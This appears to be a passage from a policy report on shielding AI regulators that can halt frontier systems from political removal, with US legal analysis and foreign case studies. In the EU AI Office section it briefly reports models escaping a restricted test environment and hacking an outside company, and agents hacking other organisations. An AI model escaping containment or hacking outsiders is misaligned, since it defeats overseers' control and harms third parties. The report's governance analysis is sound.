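Congress could instead protect the person who signs the findings but not the head of the agency. A department secretary, removable at will, would appoint a chief evaluator and could dismiss the evaluator only for cause. The Supreme Court accepted protection for an inferior officer in 1886 and again in *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988. One old objection to this arrangement has become weaker. In 2010 the Court rejected two layers of protection between an official and the President, but only one layer remains if the President can dismiss the secretary at will.

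However, the precedents may not cover an official who could stop the country's leading AI company. In recent years the Court has described the exception as covering inferior officers "with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", and such an official would fit that description badly. The Congressional Research Service also raises the possibility that after *Slaughter* a president could remove an inferior officer without going through the department head.

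Even if the protection holds, an inferior officer must have a superior who can correct her decisions. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), which concerned judges in the patent office, the Court required that a Senate-confirmed superior be able to review their decisions. A president who disliked a finding could tell the secretary to reverse it. If the secretary refused, the president could dismiss the secretary and try the next person in line. When Richard Nixon wanted to remove the prosecutor investigating Watergate in 1973, his attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office before a third official carried out the order.

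That episode also shows why the design has some value. Nixon had to go through three officials before one carried out his order, and the firing caused a public uproar. If the law required the secretary to publish the evaluator's finding and give written reasons for reversing it, the public could see that a presidential appointee had overruled the expert, and a judge could examine the reasons.

### Private verifiers

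The President cannot fire people who do not work for the government. Wilf-Townsend therefore thinks *Slaughter* strengthens the case for private auditors who test AI systems under public oversight. Before the ruling, the usual arguments for such auditors were that they could pay more than the civil service and adapt faster. The government could also give them long contracts that it could end only through a formal process. He neither expects nor wants full independence, since he thinks a regulator should answer to the public somehow.

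Freedman takes the proposal further in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such auditors, which he calls independent verification organisations. He would "insulate the facts instead" of the politics. The organisations would compete to measure risks against standards set by Congress or by rule, and would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Elected officials would still decide what to do about the results, including whether to order a halt.

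Keeping the power to halt AI within a public body also reduces legal risk. The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving government power to private parties, and Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Supreme Court may enforce it more strictly. Letting a private firm measure a system is legally safer than letting the firm's verdict take the system off the market.

Money is the more familiar difficulty. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace that auditor after an unfavorable report. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had others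 repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

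An AI law could copy all of these rules, though they might work less well. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few companies build frontier systems and few outsiders can test them. Random assignment does little to make audits independent if there are three qualified auditors and two of them hope for other work from the same developer. Capability tests are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements, because a second team may fail to find a dangerous ability that the first team found by luck or skill. Even so, the main lesson from Gujarat still applies, which is that the developer should not choose or pay the auditor.

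In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. A Connecticut law from the same year creates a pilot programme in which state-approved organisations assess AI systems. As Wilf-Townsend describes them, neither law gives an auditor the power to stop a release. Auditing a company's practices is also different from testing its system, because a company can follow its own procedures and still build something dangerous.

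A hostile president could get around the auditors without corrupting them. If a federal agency accredits them, he could have it withdraw the licence of a troublesome one or approve several lenient ones. He could also ignore them. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without waiting for outside experts to agree, and nothing in Freedman's plan would have made it wait. Private findings need a law that attaches consequences to ignoring them, for instance by requiring officials to answer them in writing before clearing or halting a system.

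### State regulators

Article II of the US Constitution doesn't govern how a state arranges its own government. Under its own constitution, a state could create an AI commission whose members serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause, and the president could not dismiss them. The commission could set thresholds, make findings and issue halt orders, the full set of powers that a protected federal body can no longer have.

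A state's reach depends on where companies work and sell. California could regulate training directly, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there, although a company could move the work to data centres elsewhere. Any state could ban the sale of a dangerous system to its own residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, California's ban on the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the animals. A small state would have less influence, since a developer could stop selling there and continue its work.

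The federal government's main way to block state AI laws is preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress could pass a statute that bars states from regulating frontier AI. A president cannot impose such a ban alone, but he can ask courts to find that state laws conflict with existing federal law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

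The worst outcome would be a federal law that displaced state law and then went unenforced. Bednar and Phillips point to labour law, where federal law overrides much state law, so workers may have nowhere to go when the national board lacks a quorum. A president can therefore stop enforcement across a whole field of law by dismissing a few board members. A federal AI statute could prevent this by leaving state rules in force, or by reviving them whenever the federal body cannot act.

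Freedman suggests that Congress could also empower states to act on the same test results as federal officials. State attorneys general already enforce some federal consumer laws. But the Court warned in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress could weaken the President by having state officers execute federal law, and lawyers could cite that warning alongside *Slaughter* to challenge such an arrangement. States' legal position is stronger when they enforce their own laws.

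### When a court removes only the protection

Congress might pass a law with for-cause removal anyway, hoping that the Court would make an exception for AI. The danger is that the Court could strike down the protection but leave the body's powers in place. When judges find one part of a statute unconstitutional, they usually strike out only that part if the rest can work without it, a practice called severability. In the cases on the auditing board in 2010 and the consumer bureau in 2020, the Court removed the protection and left the agency's powers intact. Seven justices supported that result in 2020, including several who thought the protection was lawful.

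A halting body would then keep every power Congress had given it, but the president could dismiss its members at will. Sotomayor's complaint of a "bait and switch" would apply to it too. Roberts replied in a footnote that anyone who believes Congress would have preferred no agency at all can make that argument when a case raises the point.

Congress can write into a law what should happen if a court strikes down part of it. It expected a legal challenge to the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, so it included a fallback in case a court rejected the Comptroller General's role in the budget cuts. A congressman sued within hours of the President's signature. Under the fallback, the two budget offices would send their figures to a temporary joint committee of Congress, which had five days to put them into a resolution. Both houses would vote on the resolution without amendments, and the cuts would take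 effect if the President signed it.

The Act's defenders asked the Supreme Court to save the Comptroller General's role by striking down Congress's power to remove him, which dated from 1921. Chief Justice Burger refused to guess which law Congress valued more. The Act included a fallback in case the Comptroller General's role was struck down, so he let the fallback take effect. Congress used it that same month to reaffirm $11.7 billion of cuts, and President Reagan signed the resolution.

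In 1987, however, Congress rewrote the procedure and gave the final calculation to the President's budget office, which the House had distrusted in 1985. Members evidently preferred leaving painful cuts to an official over voting for them every time. They might tire just as quickly of voting on AI systems.

For an AI body, the choice of fallback depends on which risk worries Congress more. If it is a president who punishes companies, the power to issue halt orders should lapse along with the members' protection from removal. If it is a president who lets dangerous systems through, the ban should stay and the power to grant exceptions should lapse. The clause should also take effect when a president dismisses a member without cause and a court refuses to reinstate her, without waiting for a final judgment on the protection, which took fifteen months in Slaughter's case.

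### A statute built from these parts

In the strongest version, Congress would write the thresholds into the statute and ban the release of any system above them without approval. Training beyond a higher threshold would also need approval. The ban would apply from the first day, whether or not the President had appointed anyone. No official would be guaranteed a job for life or for a fixed term.

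An office of Congress would oversee the testing. It would assign accredited private testers at random, pay them from a common fund that developers would have to finance, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. It would publish a report on each system, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon. The report would not be legally binding, which would keep the office within the limits set by *Bowsher*.

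A five-member commission in the executive branch would decide whether to approve a system, and the President could dismiss its members at will. Approval would need four votes, even if seats were vacant, and the commission would have to give written reasons that addressed the testers' report. A majority of the members in office could halt a system already on the market. Because a president could misuse that power against a company he disliked, the halt would lapse after 30 days unless the commission had persuaded a federal judge that the evidence supported it. Lifting a halt that a judge had confirmed would also take four votes.

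If the Justice Department did not enforce the ban, rival developers who had lost business because of a violation could sue to enforce it. States would keep their own laws and could act on the published reports. If a court struck down the four-vote rule, the commission would lose its power to approve systems, and a developer could release a system only with a resolution of Congress, on the Gramm-Rudman timetable.

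## How do other countries and international organisations protect such bodies?

The *Slaughter* ruling interprets the US Constitution, so lawmakers elsewhere can still bar governments from dismissing regulators at will, and many have done so. But, as with central banks, a body can be much less independent in practice than the law suggests. The table gives the removal rule for six bodies and the main weakness each has shown.

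| Body | Rule on removing its head | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authorities | Only on grounds set by law, enforced by the EU's court | Slow remedies, uneven enforcement |
| EU AI Office | No special protection, part of the European Commission | The Commission also negotiates trade |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | Only on listed grounds, with the consent of both houses of parliament for incapacity or misconduct | Parliament can shrink its powers |
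| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Incapacity or misbehaviour | The chair resigned under pressure |
| UK AI Security Institute | No special protection, part of a ministry | No power to stop anything |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | None in the treaty | Member states voted the head out |

### "Complete independence" in Europe

In 1995 the European Union required every member state to have an authority enforcing data protection law, which limits what companies and governments may do with people's personal information. These authorities can ban a company from processing data, so they are fairly similar to a body that can halt AI. The law required them to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase.

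EU law required data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", which Germany interpreted narrowly. Its regional governments oversaw the authorities that dealt with private companies and could replace their decisions. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that government oversight was an internal check on legality. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It held that the authorities must also be free of instructions and pressure from the state, because a government may want the data for itself or may favour companies that matter to the local economy.

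The Court thought the mere risk that a German government would interfere was enough, without proof that one had. Officials who know that a government can overrule them may adjust their decisions in advance, which the Court calls "prior compliance". Such influence leaves almost no evidence, so a rule that required proof of it would rarely help anyone.

Germany's best argument was that officials with power over citizens and companies should answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. The Court replied that politicians keep other means of control. Parliament or the government can choose the authority's leaders, parliament can define its powers and demand reports, and judges can review its decisions. In 2012 the Court went further and ruled against Austria because the Austrian authority was formally part of the civil service. Peers (2014) explains that this could make the authority appear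 partial.

The clearest case of removal comes from Hungary. András Jóri became its data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term, and parliament could force him out early only on narrow grounds and by a two-thirds vote. Hungary ended his term early without using that procedure. It adopted a new constitution, replaced his office with a new authority from January 2012, and appointed someone else to head it for nine years.

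In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted Hungary's argument that a country may reorganise its own institutions, but held that it must still let the person in office finish the term. The old and new bodies did essentially the same work, so the change of structure did not justify removing him. Without this rule, a government could remove any protected official by abolishing the office and creating a similar one.

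The remedy was poor, though. The judgment came more than two years after Jóri lost his post and less than six months before his term would have ended. Hungary pointed out that it could reinstate him only by dismissing his successor, who also had a protected term, and the Court left Hungary to decide how to comply. An AI law could avoid this problem by making any replacement temporary until a court has ruled.

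One of these authorities has already halted a leading AI system. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate, but no minister could reverse it. The order concerned privacy rather than catastrophic danger, and it affected only one medium-sized market. But the authority published its reasons and lifted the order when OpenAI met its conditions. That procedure was much closer to fair than the one used for the American order against Anthropic in June 2026.

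European regulators with the same guarantee of independence differ widely in how active they are, so the guarantee is not enough to make a regulator active. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, count 416 fines by the German authorities in 2024 and 281 by the Spanish one, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. They also report that Ireland's authority, which leads on most of the big American platforms, has never completed an inquiry into Google. It did, however, fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

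### The AI Office

For frontier AI, the EU instead relies on its executive, the European Commission, which alone may enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The 2024 Act refers throughout to an "AI Office", but under a definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, those references mean the Commission. The Commission gives the enforcement work to the office, whose staff are ordinary Commission officials. A member state that set up its data protection authority this way would very probably lose in court, as Austria did.

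The EU treaties give the Commission some protection of its own by forbidding commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a minister in Paris cannot order the office to spare a French developer. But the commissioners have other aims, including good relations with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 while the United States was threatening tariffs, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally delayed a fine on Google in early 2026 after her competition officials had prepared it. Zenner is not a neutral observer, because he works for a member of the European Parliament who has criticised the Commission's enforcement, but the Commission's list of duties clearly shows the conflict between policing companies and bargaining with their government.

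The office has considerable powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A company that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

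The law, as given in the European Commission's *Article 93*, sets an oddly loose test for its strongest measure, withdrawing a model. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern", but for a withdrawal it need only consider the step "necessary and appropriate". That leaves a lot of room for a commissioner who wants to punish a company or one who wants to do nothing.

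A panel of independent scientists provides a partial check on the office. By majority vote, it can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The Act also applies mainly once companies put a model on the EU market, and it generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that it was unclear whether the Act applied. The Commission can therefore order something like a halt on release or use, but probably not a halt during training.

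So far the EU's AI Office has asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission was asking both companies for more details. The lack of stronger action could reflect political caution, but three months is not long for a new regulator with only about 40 people in its AI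 safety unit.

Zenner and Koomen want to move enforcement to a new agency with power to investigate and fine the largest online services and AI developers. EU case law makes this difficult because, since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU institutions may not give wide discretion to an outside body. But in 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling in an emergency, because the law set out precisely when it could do so. An AI agency would have the best chance of passing the same test if the law gave it measurable thresholds and a fixed list of dangers.

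### Japan after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it. The agency knew by 2006 that a tsunami higher than the ground at the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all the plant's power, but it did not force the owner, Tepco, to fix this. In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, although the plant was designed for only 5.7. Tepco gave the agency the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake sent a wave of about 14 metres over the plant, and three reactors melted down.

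A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. Ministers had not needed to dismiss a strict regulator, because the nuclear safety agency's officials had built their careers in a ministry that wanted the reactors to run. Protection from removal would therefore have done little to change their decisions.

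Japan's parliament passed a law in 2012 creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, citing among its reasons the problems that arise when one organisation both promotes and regulates nuclear energy. The law puts the authority under the environment ministry and requires its five members to exercise their powers independently. World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* describes the design as an imitation of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from which Trump later dismissed Christopher Hanson.

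The Japanese version has stronger protection. The prime minister appoints members for five years with the consent of both houses of parliament, and must dismiss a member who goes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or takes a job in the nuclear industry. The prime minister may also dismiss a member for incapacity, breach of duty or unbecoming conduct, but only after hearing the authority's opinion and getting the consent of both houses. Members may not hold office in a political party, and the authority must publish rules on research donations to members from nuclear companies.

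The law also provides for a crisis in which the members cannot meet. The authority normally needs its chairman and two other members for a quorum, but in a nuclear emergency the chairman may act alone on listed matters and must report to the next meeting. A body that might have to stop an AI system overnight could use a similar rule, as long as it covered halts and not approvals.

The authority's hardest public test was over the Tsuruga 2 reactor, on the Sea of Japan. Safety standards from 2013 forbid reactors above an active fault, a crack in the rock that could move in an earthquake. Expert panels concluded in 2013 and 2015 that an active fault ran under Tsuruga 2. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, disputed this and applied in November 2015 to restart the reactor. The review took nearly nine years, partly because the authority discovered that the company had rewritten some of its geological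 data.

World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* reports that the authority's reviewers concluded in 2024 that the possibility of an active fault under the reactor "cannot be denied". On 13 November that year the authority refused the restart, the first time it had rejected a reactor under the new standards. ABC News called the decision a setback for Japan because the government wanted more reactors running. The company said it was disappointed and would apply again.

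The wording matters as much as the result because it required the owner to show that the fault was not active, rather than requiring the authority to prove that it was. An AI law could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer. This would help officials resist pressure, since they could point to missing evidence instead of defending their own forecast. However, some safe systems would stay off the market.

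But Tsuruga 2 was a fairly easy reactor to refuse, because it had stood idle since 2011 and refusing it took away no electricity. When the government's whole energy policy was at stake, the authority gave way more readily. In February 2023 it voted four to one for a change that allowed reactors to run for more than 60 years by not counting time spent offline. The dissenting member, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific finding justified the change, and another member who voted for it complained of being rushed. Parliament then moved the time limit from the safety law to a law that the industry ministry administers.

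Political and industry pressure can also reach a regulator through appointments. Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who led the early work on the fault at Tsuruga, left in 2014 when his first, shortened term ended. Power companies and their allies in parliament had criticised him, and one of the two new members had accepted money from the nuclear industry. Shimazaki may have wanted to leave. But renewable terms like Japan's leave room for such pressure, whereas a single long term, like that of the European Central Bank's board members, would not.

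### Britain's drive for growth

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can block mergers and order companies to change how they do business. In 2023 it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, then allowed a revised deal. Microsoft's president complained that the first decision was bad for Britain, and many investors agreed. Keir Starmer's government, elected in 2024 on a promise of economic growth, told regulators to take growth more seriously.

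On 21 January 2025 the UK government announced that Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, was stepping down. He had served less than half of his five-year term. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, replaced him temporarily. Under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, a minister may remove the chair for incapacity or misbehaviour, but nobody accused Bokkerink of either and no minister used the power. Newspapers reported that ministers had pushed him out because they were unhappy with his plans for growth. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said he had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

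Statutory protection did not help because it applies only to dismissal. William Humphrey refused Roosevelt's request to resign, which forced Roosevelt to dismiss him openly. When an official resigns, the courts have no dismissal to review, and a minister who controls the authority's budget and future powers can make staying unattractive in many ways. A law for an AI body can reduce the incentive to press a chair to resign by letting the remaining members choose an acting chair, so that the minister cannot put an ally in the post straight away.

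It is hard to say how much the change affected decisions. Six weeks later the authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law. Critics linked this decision to the new chair, but the authority had reached the same conclusion about Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, under Bokkerink. In October 2025 it brought Google's search business, and then Apple's and Google's mobile platforms, under strict new rules.

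The authority's structure probably helped. Groups drawn from a separate panel of experts, not the chair, decide in-depth merger cases, so replacing the chair cannot directly change the result. The government has since proposed replacing the panel with a committee of the authority's board. That may make decisions quicker and more consistent, but it would also bring them closer to people whom ministers choose for their views on growth.

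The AI Security Institute, Britain's best-known AI body, has none of these safeguards. It tests frontier models for dangerous abilities but cannot stop a release. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no founding statute and is staffed by civil servants. Developers give it access to their models by voluntary agreement. Without needing a vote in Parliament, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

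Kyle said in November 2024 that legislation would turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The present arrangement has advantages. The institute started work within months, has access to classified information about weapons, and can brief ministers privately. Companies may also show more to testers who cannot punish them. If Parliament gave the same people power to issue halt orders, they would need much stronger protection, and companies might cooperate less. This is a reason to keep testers and decision-makers separate.

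### The removal of José Bustani

Answering to many governments may not protect the head of an international body from any one of them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects factories and supervises the destruction of chemical weapons under a treaty that took effect in 1997. In 2000 its member states unanimously reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a term that was to run until 2005.

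In early 2002 the United States demanded that Bustani step down. John Bolton, the American official in charge of arms control, accused him of mismanaging money and staff and of acting without consulting member states. Bustani was trying to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there, and he has always said that Washington wanted him out because it feared this would undermine its case for war. Both explanations could be true. The organisation did have serious money problems, though partly because members, including the United States, paid late.

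The United States first failed to get enough votes in the organisation's Executive Council. It then called a special conference of all the member states, which removed Bustani on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Removal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so fewer than half of the countries present were enough. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and many delegates feared that the organisation would collapse if the country stopped paying.

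The treaty contained no procedure for dismissing a director-general, and Bustani's opponents treated this omission as permission to remove him. He took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for dozens of international bodies. The organisation he had led argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its member states.

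In July 2003 the tribunal ruled for Bustani. It held that governments must not be free to remove an official they appointed for a fixed term whenever their politics change. It said they could end his term early only in exceptional cases, such as grave misconduct, and only after an impartial body had given him a proper chance to defend himself. The tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded him his pay for the rest of the term, plus €50,000 for the injury to his reputation and feelings.

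Bustani did not return to his post. The organisation had appointed a successor a year earlier, and the United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003. He won almost completely on the law, but the governments that wanted him gone lost only their share of the damages, which all the members paid. The same would happen to the head of an AI body if a tribunal could only award damages after a removal.

### What an international AI body would need

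Finland and Norway lead an initiative, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports it, while the US government opposes international regulation, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also reports that Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders support. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators but cannot give them orders.

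A monitoring body would issue findings, and national governments would decide what to do about them. Neither proposal would create a world regulator that could halt a company's training run. The body's head could still be in Bustani's position. Most frontier developers are American, so the most unwelcome findings would often concern American companies, and if the United States joined, it would be the natural choice to pay the largest share of the budget.

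A treaty could prevent much of this by listing the grounds for dismissal, having a panel of judges examine the evidence before member states vote, and keeping the director in office until the panel has ruled. It could also require two-thirds of all members to vote for dismissal, rather than two-thirds of those voting. Bustani would have kept his job under that rule, since only 48 of the organisation's roughly 145 members voted against him. Capping each country's share of the budget at, say, 10 percent would weaken the threat to stop paying, but poorer members would have to pay more. None of these rules would prevent a powerful country from leaving the treaty.

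The chemical weapons treaty also has a good way of protecting inspections that doesn't depend on protecting anyone's job. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request an inspection at short notice, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so a government that wanted to block an inspection would have to win over 30 others in half a day, and pressuring the director-general would not be enough. An AI treaty could use the same rule for inspections of data centres, but the rule went untested in the chemical weapons treaty's first 28 years because no country requested such an inspection.

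## Should a body with the power to halt an industry be independent at all?

Japan's parliament and the European Union's judges shielded regulators because they expected politicians to interfere. But interference by elected politicians is also how voters get a say, and they may care more about a decision to stop the country's leading AI company than about most laws Congress passes. So people who agree that a body should have the power to halt frontier AI still disagree about whether it should be independent.

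### Why politicians might decide badly

Politicians have a reason to favour release, because the gains may arrive before the next election while a catastrophe may come only years later. But public debt and climate policy have the same problem, and most countries leave both to elected politicians, so short-sightedness alone is a weak reason to take a decision away from them.

The small number of companies is a better reason for independence. Wilf-Townsend thinks frontier AI could become an industry of a few "national champion" companies with a large share of market value, national prestige and government contracts. A president and such a company can do a lot for each other. Wilf-Townsend uses the economist Luigi Zingales's term "Medici vicious circle" to describe companies using market power to gain political power, which they then use to gain more of the market. A halting body would be very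 useful for this, since a president who controlled it could have it clear a friendly company's system and stop a rival's.

A president who cannot dismiss officials cannot promise how they will vote, which makes it harder to include them in such a bargain. But removal protection does not stop the company from approaching them directly, for instance with the prospect of a well-paid job. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, even suggest that an agency's dependence on the companies it regulates may strengthen its independence from politicians.

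Mukunda's column *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 67 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and argues that an apolitical expert agency would be far more likely to win their trust. The poll measures distrust of the government as a whole, so it does not show that removal protection would reassure anyone. But the argument is plausible for halt orders. Some people suspected that the June 2026 order against Anthropic was a punishment, and they would have had less reason to suspect this if the order had come from a bipartisan body whose members the President could not dismiss.

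Mukunda's historical examples are less convincing. Boeing lobbied for lighter oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration, and 346 people later died in two crashes of its 737 MAX. Wall Street pushed for loose regulation before the financial crisis of 2008. Both cases show the harm weak regulation can do, but the pressure came from industry, and protection from removal does not stop industry lobbying. The Federal Reserve, the most independent of the financial regulators, also failed to prevent the 2008 crisis.

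### Whom voters can dismiss

Chief Justice Roberts argues in *Slaughter* that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". An independent body makes that harder. Hanretty and Koop write that one reason politicians respect a regulator's independence is that it lets them shift blame for unpopular decisions. A president who privately welcomed a halt on AI could still publicly denounce the commissioners who ordered it.

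Elections are a crude way to judge one decision, however. A president faces the voters on hundreds of issues at once, and a second-term president like Trump cannot run again. Voters also can't judge a decision if they can't see the evidence. Wilf-Townsend warns that the executive branch can easily declare a model unfit for release and then use technical details or confidentiality to keep outsiders from checking.

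Justice Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration, and that presidents had other ways to influence protected commissions. They often chose the chair, for example, and could shape policy through the budget process. She said nobody could seriously doubt that the Federal Trade Commission's priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. Her point is a good answer to the charge that commissioners were unaccountable, but it also suggests that protection gave them less independence than its defenders sometimes claim.

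Roberts also doubts that independence from the President frees an agency from politics. He quotes a 2001 article in which Justice Kagan, then a law professor, argued that insulating officials from the President tends to "enhance Congress's own authority" over their work. Kagan nevertheless joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

The trade commission's history supports the point in her article. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board scoffed that the plan would make the agency a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. The commissioners' full protection from dismissal by the President did not prevent Congress from doing this.

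Congress can bind an agency only by passing a law in public, usually with the President's signature, while a president who can dismiss commissioners at will needs nobody's agreement. A committee chair can still put pressure on an agency through hearings and budget threats, and an AI company might need to win over only a few such people. So an independent body would still answer to politicians, but they would find it harder to act quickly or in secret.

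### Insulating only the facts

Freedman thinks elected institutions should settle the political question of how safe is safe enough, and his plan for private testers would protect only the evidence. He thinks commissioners' protection from removal was always "real on paper only", because a commissioner gained by cooperating with a president and suffered for defying one. If states, federal agencies and the public all have the same test results, he argues, no administration can make an inconvenient result disappear by ignoring it.

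A reader commenting on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes. The reader argues that law and liability support the independence of ordinary auditors, whereas Freedman's testers would rely on the credibility they had earned.

The answer probably depends on whether testers find a system safe or dangerous. If they find it safe and the president halts it anyway, the company has the money and lawyers to sue, and a published report to show a judge. If they find it dangerous and the president allows it, there may be no one with the right to sue. Insulating the fact-finding from politics would therefore protect companies from politicians better than it would protect the public from a dangerous system.

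The facts are also harder to separate from politics than Freedman implies. *The Separation of Powers*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that opposes much government regulation, argues that findings are rarely undisputed and that even undisputed findings don't dictate a policy. Freedman would accept the second claim, but the first is a problem for him. Suppose testers give 200 beginners a difficult laboratory task. Of the 100 who have an AI system's help, 12 succeed, compared with 8 of the 100 who don't. The difference could easily be due to chance. Whether the testers report a danger depends on how much proof they require, which depends on whether they worry more about false alarms or missed dangers. Congress could set the standard of proof in advance, but it can't foresee every test.

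Freedman's plan also relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff work for the Commerce Department. Mukunda reports that in February 2026 the administration completed a policy that would let it remove job protections from 50,000 career officials in roles that influence policy. Opponents are challenging the policy in court. He warns that if it survives, a government tester could lose her job for finding a favoured company's model unsafe.

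### What investors need

Some supporters of independence base their case on investors rather than voters. In *Why Trump v. Slaughter won't scare off AI investment*, the economist Jamison (2026) imagines a company deciding whether to spend $15 billion on data centres for training frontier AI. A government may be tempted to change its policy once the data centres are built, as with the houses on the flood plain. After *Slaughter*, some commentators feared that companies would expect regulation to last only until the next election and would invest less. Mukunda shares this worry because he thinks the industry can plan around rules it dislikes, but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim.

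Jamison thinks they exaggerate. He attributes stability in the United States to a "credibility triangle" of Congress, agencies and courts. Congress defines what an agency may do, the agency must follow slow procedures to change its rules, and judges check the result. He points out that policy on mergers, communications and finance swung substantially between administrations even when commissioners were protected from removal. State commissions, which *Slaughter* does not affect, regulate much of the electricity supply that data centres need.

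He is persuasive about rules but less so about halt orders. Changing a rule can take years, but the order against Anthropic was issued in one letter and ended after 18 days, before most lawsuits would have finished. An investor worried about such orders would benefit more from published standards and a quick appeal than from commissioners who are protected from removal, because an independent body with a vague mandate could be as unpredictable as a president.

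The American Enterprise Institute, which published Jamison's article, has also published a less relaxed view. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* argues that closer White House control ties regulation to shifting political priorities, which creates uncertainty even when the policies are sound. Jamison accepts that if uncertainty grows, companies will delay projects and demand higher returns. These effects would be difficult to measure for AI, because investment also depends on demand, interest rates and the supply of chips. Neither article estimates how much investment depended on protection from removal.

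### When the body gets it wrong

If an independent body halts a safe system, the company can sue. But judges usually defer to an agency on technical facts, so the company may win only if the body broke the law or skipped a required step. The company can also lobby Congress for a new law, or wait for the president to appoint new members as seats become vacant. All of this takes time, and meanwhile people go without a safe product.

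If the body clears a dangerous system, nobody has the same reason to complain, because the developer is happy and the public may not know that anything is wrong. If someone discovers the mistake in time, the president can use other powers, such as export controls, to stop the system. An independent body would therefore not be the only protection against a dangerous release. But no one can correct the mistake once the developer has published the system for anyone to download.

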